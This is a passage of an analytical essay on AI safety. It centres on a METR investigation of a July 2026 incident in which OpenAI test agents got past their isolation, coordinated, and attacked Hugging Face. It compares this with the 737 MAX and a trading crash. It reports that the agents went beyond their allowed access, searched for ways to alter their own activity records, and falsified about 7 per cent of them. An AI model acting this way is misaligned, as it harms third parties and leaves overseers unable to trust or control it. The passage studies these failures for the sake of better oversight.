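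METR acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. They accepted no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They didn't examine earlier incidents during training, and a small part of the agents' activity was missing from their data. A critic commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the forum version of the report, wanted companies to give investigators the access and editorial independence that American air accident investigators have, and wanted the law to require this if necessary.

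The investigation also did not establish the underlying cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants later investigations to establish whether misbehaviour comes from particular training runs that rewarded it, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address that cause. This could take weeks or months. Until it is done, nobody outside the company can tell whether better isolation would be enough or whether the models would try to get around it.

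### One accident and the rate of accidents

A single well-documented case can refute a claim that something can't happen. The 737 MAX case shows that software without goals can defeat people's attempts to correct it. But a case can't show how often this happens, because estimating that also requires knowing how many times it could have happened but didn't.

After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a repair, the Boeing 737 MAX would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency based this on the expected number of flights, how often the sensor was likely to fail, and how many crews would probably cope when it did. Such an estimate can be badly wrong, but others can check each part of it.

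The 2010 report offers a much smaller comparison. In the previous twelve months, only two single-day trading programs had been as large as the May sale, and neither caused a crash. One was the same company's earlier sale, which used different software. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of the 9 per cent rule from that of a nervous market.

For AI agents, even the right unit of observation is uncertain. The 700 attackers are closer to one observation of a large group than to 700 separate observations, because each joined partly in response to messages from the others. Suppose OpenAI had run 300 comparable tests and one had ended in an attack. The best estimate of the rate would be one in 300, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about one in 12,000 to one in 54. A company deciding whether to run ten more such tests or ten thousand would need to know which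 end of that range is closer to the true rate.

Investigators also choose their cases by the harm done, so they rarely investigate a program that sold its contracts without incident, or agents that found a way to communicate but used it harmlessly. Companies could correct for this by recording every breach of isolation, including harmless ones, together with the number of agents that ran.

### Safety outside the model

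Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, draw a general lesson similar to Leveson's. They wrote in an essay that safety is not a property of the model. Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet, whose effects depended on how people and organisations used them.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a request for a persuasive email to a bank's customers. The text may be the same whether the person asking works in the bank's marketing department or wants to steal passwords, so a model can't distinguish the two. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless for honest work, and accepting them all would help thieves. The bank's email provider is better placed to detect misuse because it can observe that one sender has contacted 50,000 strangers in an hour from an address created that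 morning. They therefore want most defences placed where people use AI, and recommend audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and other methods that engineers already use for dangerous machinery.

In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) reaches a similar position through philosophy. He argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, awareness of alternatives, a conscious decision and responsibility. He concludes that AI systems have no agency because their purposes come from outside, and that talk of machines making decisions distracts from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use them. He attributes even the sudden crashes caused by trading programs to complexity or error rather than intention.

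This fits MCAS and the selling program well, but it is less helpful for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Whether or not they had intentions in Rehak's sense, they changed their plans when they learned something new, and engineers who expected them to behave like MCAS would have built the wrong defences. Rehak's conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on his definition. OpenAI chose the tasks, trained the models and built the barriers, so it is responsible for the result even if the models were agents in every sense.

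Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI catastrophes and found many bold claims about conscious or power-seeking machines but few discussions of infrastructure, company power or politics. They want researchers to spend less time on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how organisations embed AI, since any catastrophe would have to happen through those arrangements. They collected the papers in September 2024, when no agent incident like the one in July 2026 had yet occurred, so at least one documented case now supports some of what they classed as speculation.

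### When the parts are stronger than their overseers

People who expect far more capable AI object that this approach works only while the parts are less capable than whoever oversees them. A sufficiently capable agent might study its overseers, read their rules and plan around them, which aircraft and stock markets don't do. In STAMP's terms, the controlled process would then have a better model of the controller than the controller has of it.

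If an aircraft's two sensors each give a false reading on one flight in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong on only one flight in a million, so comparing them is an excellent safeguard. This calculation fails if the thing being measured can interfere with the measurement. When an agent can falsify records, the chance that two are both false depends on how good it is at falsifying them, and adding a third may help very little. METR found that agents in the July incident had looked extensively for ways to alter the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records it evaluated were falsified in places, though only on a small scale.

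AI systems can also produce more material than human overseers can review, even before they surpass those overseers in intelligence. Three investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Human oversight of that incident already depended on systems similar to the ones under investigation.

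Defenders of the institutional view can answer that a safeguard needn't be smarter than what it restrains. The exchange's pause, for example, didn't depend on understanding the crash. This is a good reply when the limit is simple and someone has confirmed that it holds. Drexler's later designs rely on such limits.

OpenAI's isolation was supposed to be such a limit, but the agents got past it without being more intelligent than the company's engineers. They needed only enough time, enough agents and a gap nobody had looked for. Before a large test, a company could look for such gaps by giving one agent a harmless, unique message and checking whether any other agent can retrieve it. This check covers only the places that people or programs choose to look, and it becomes less reassuring as agents get better than they are at finding places to hide things.
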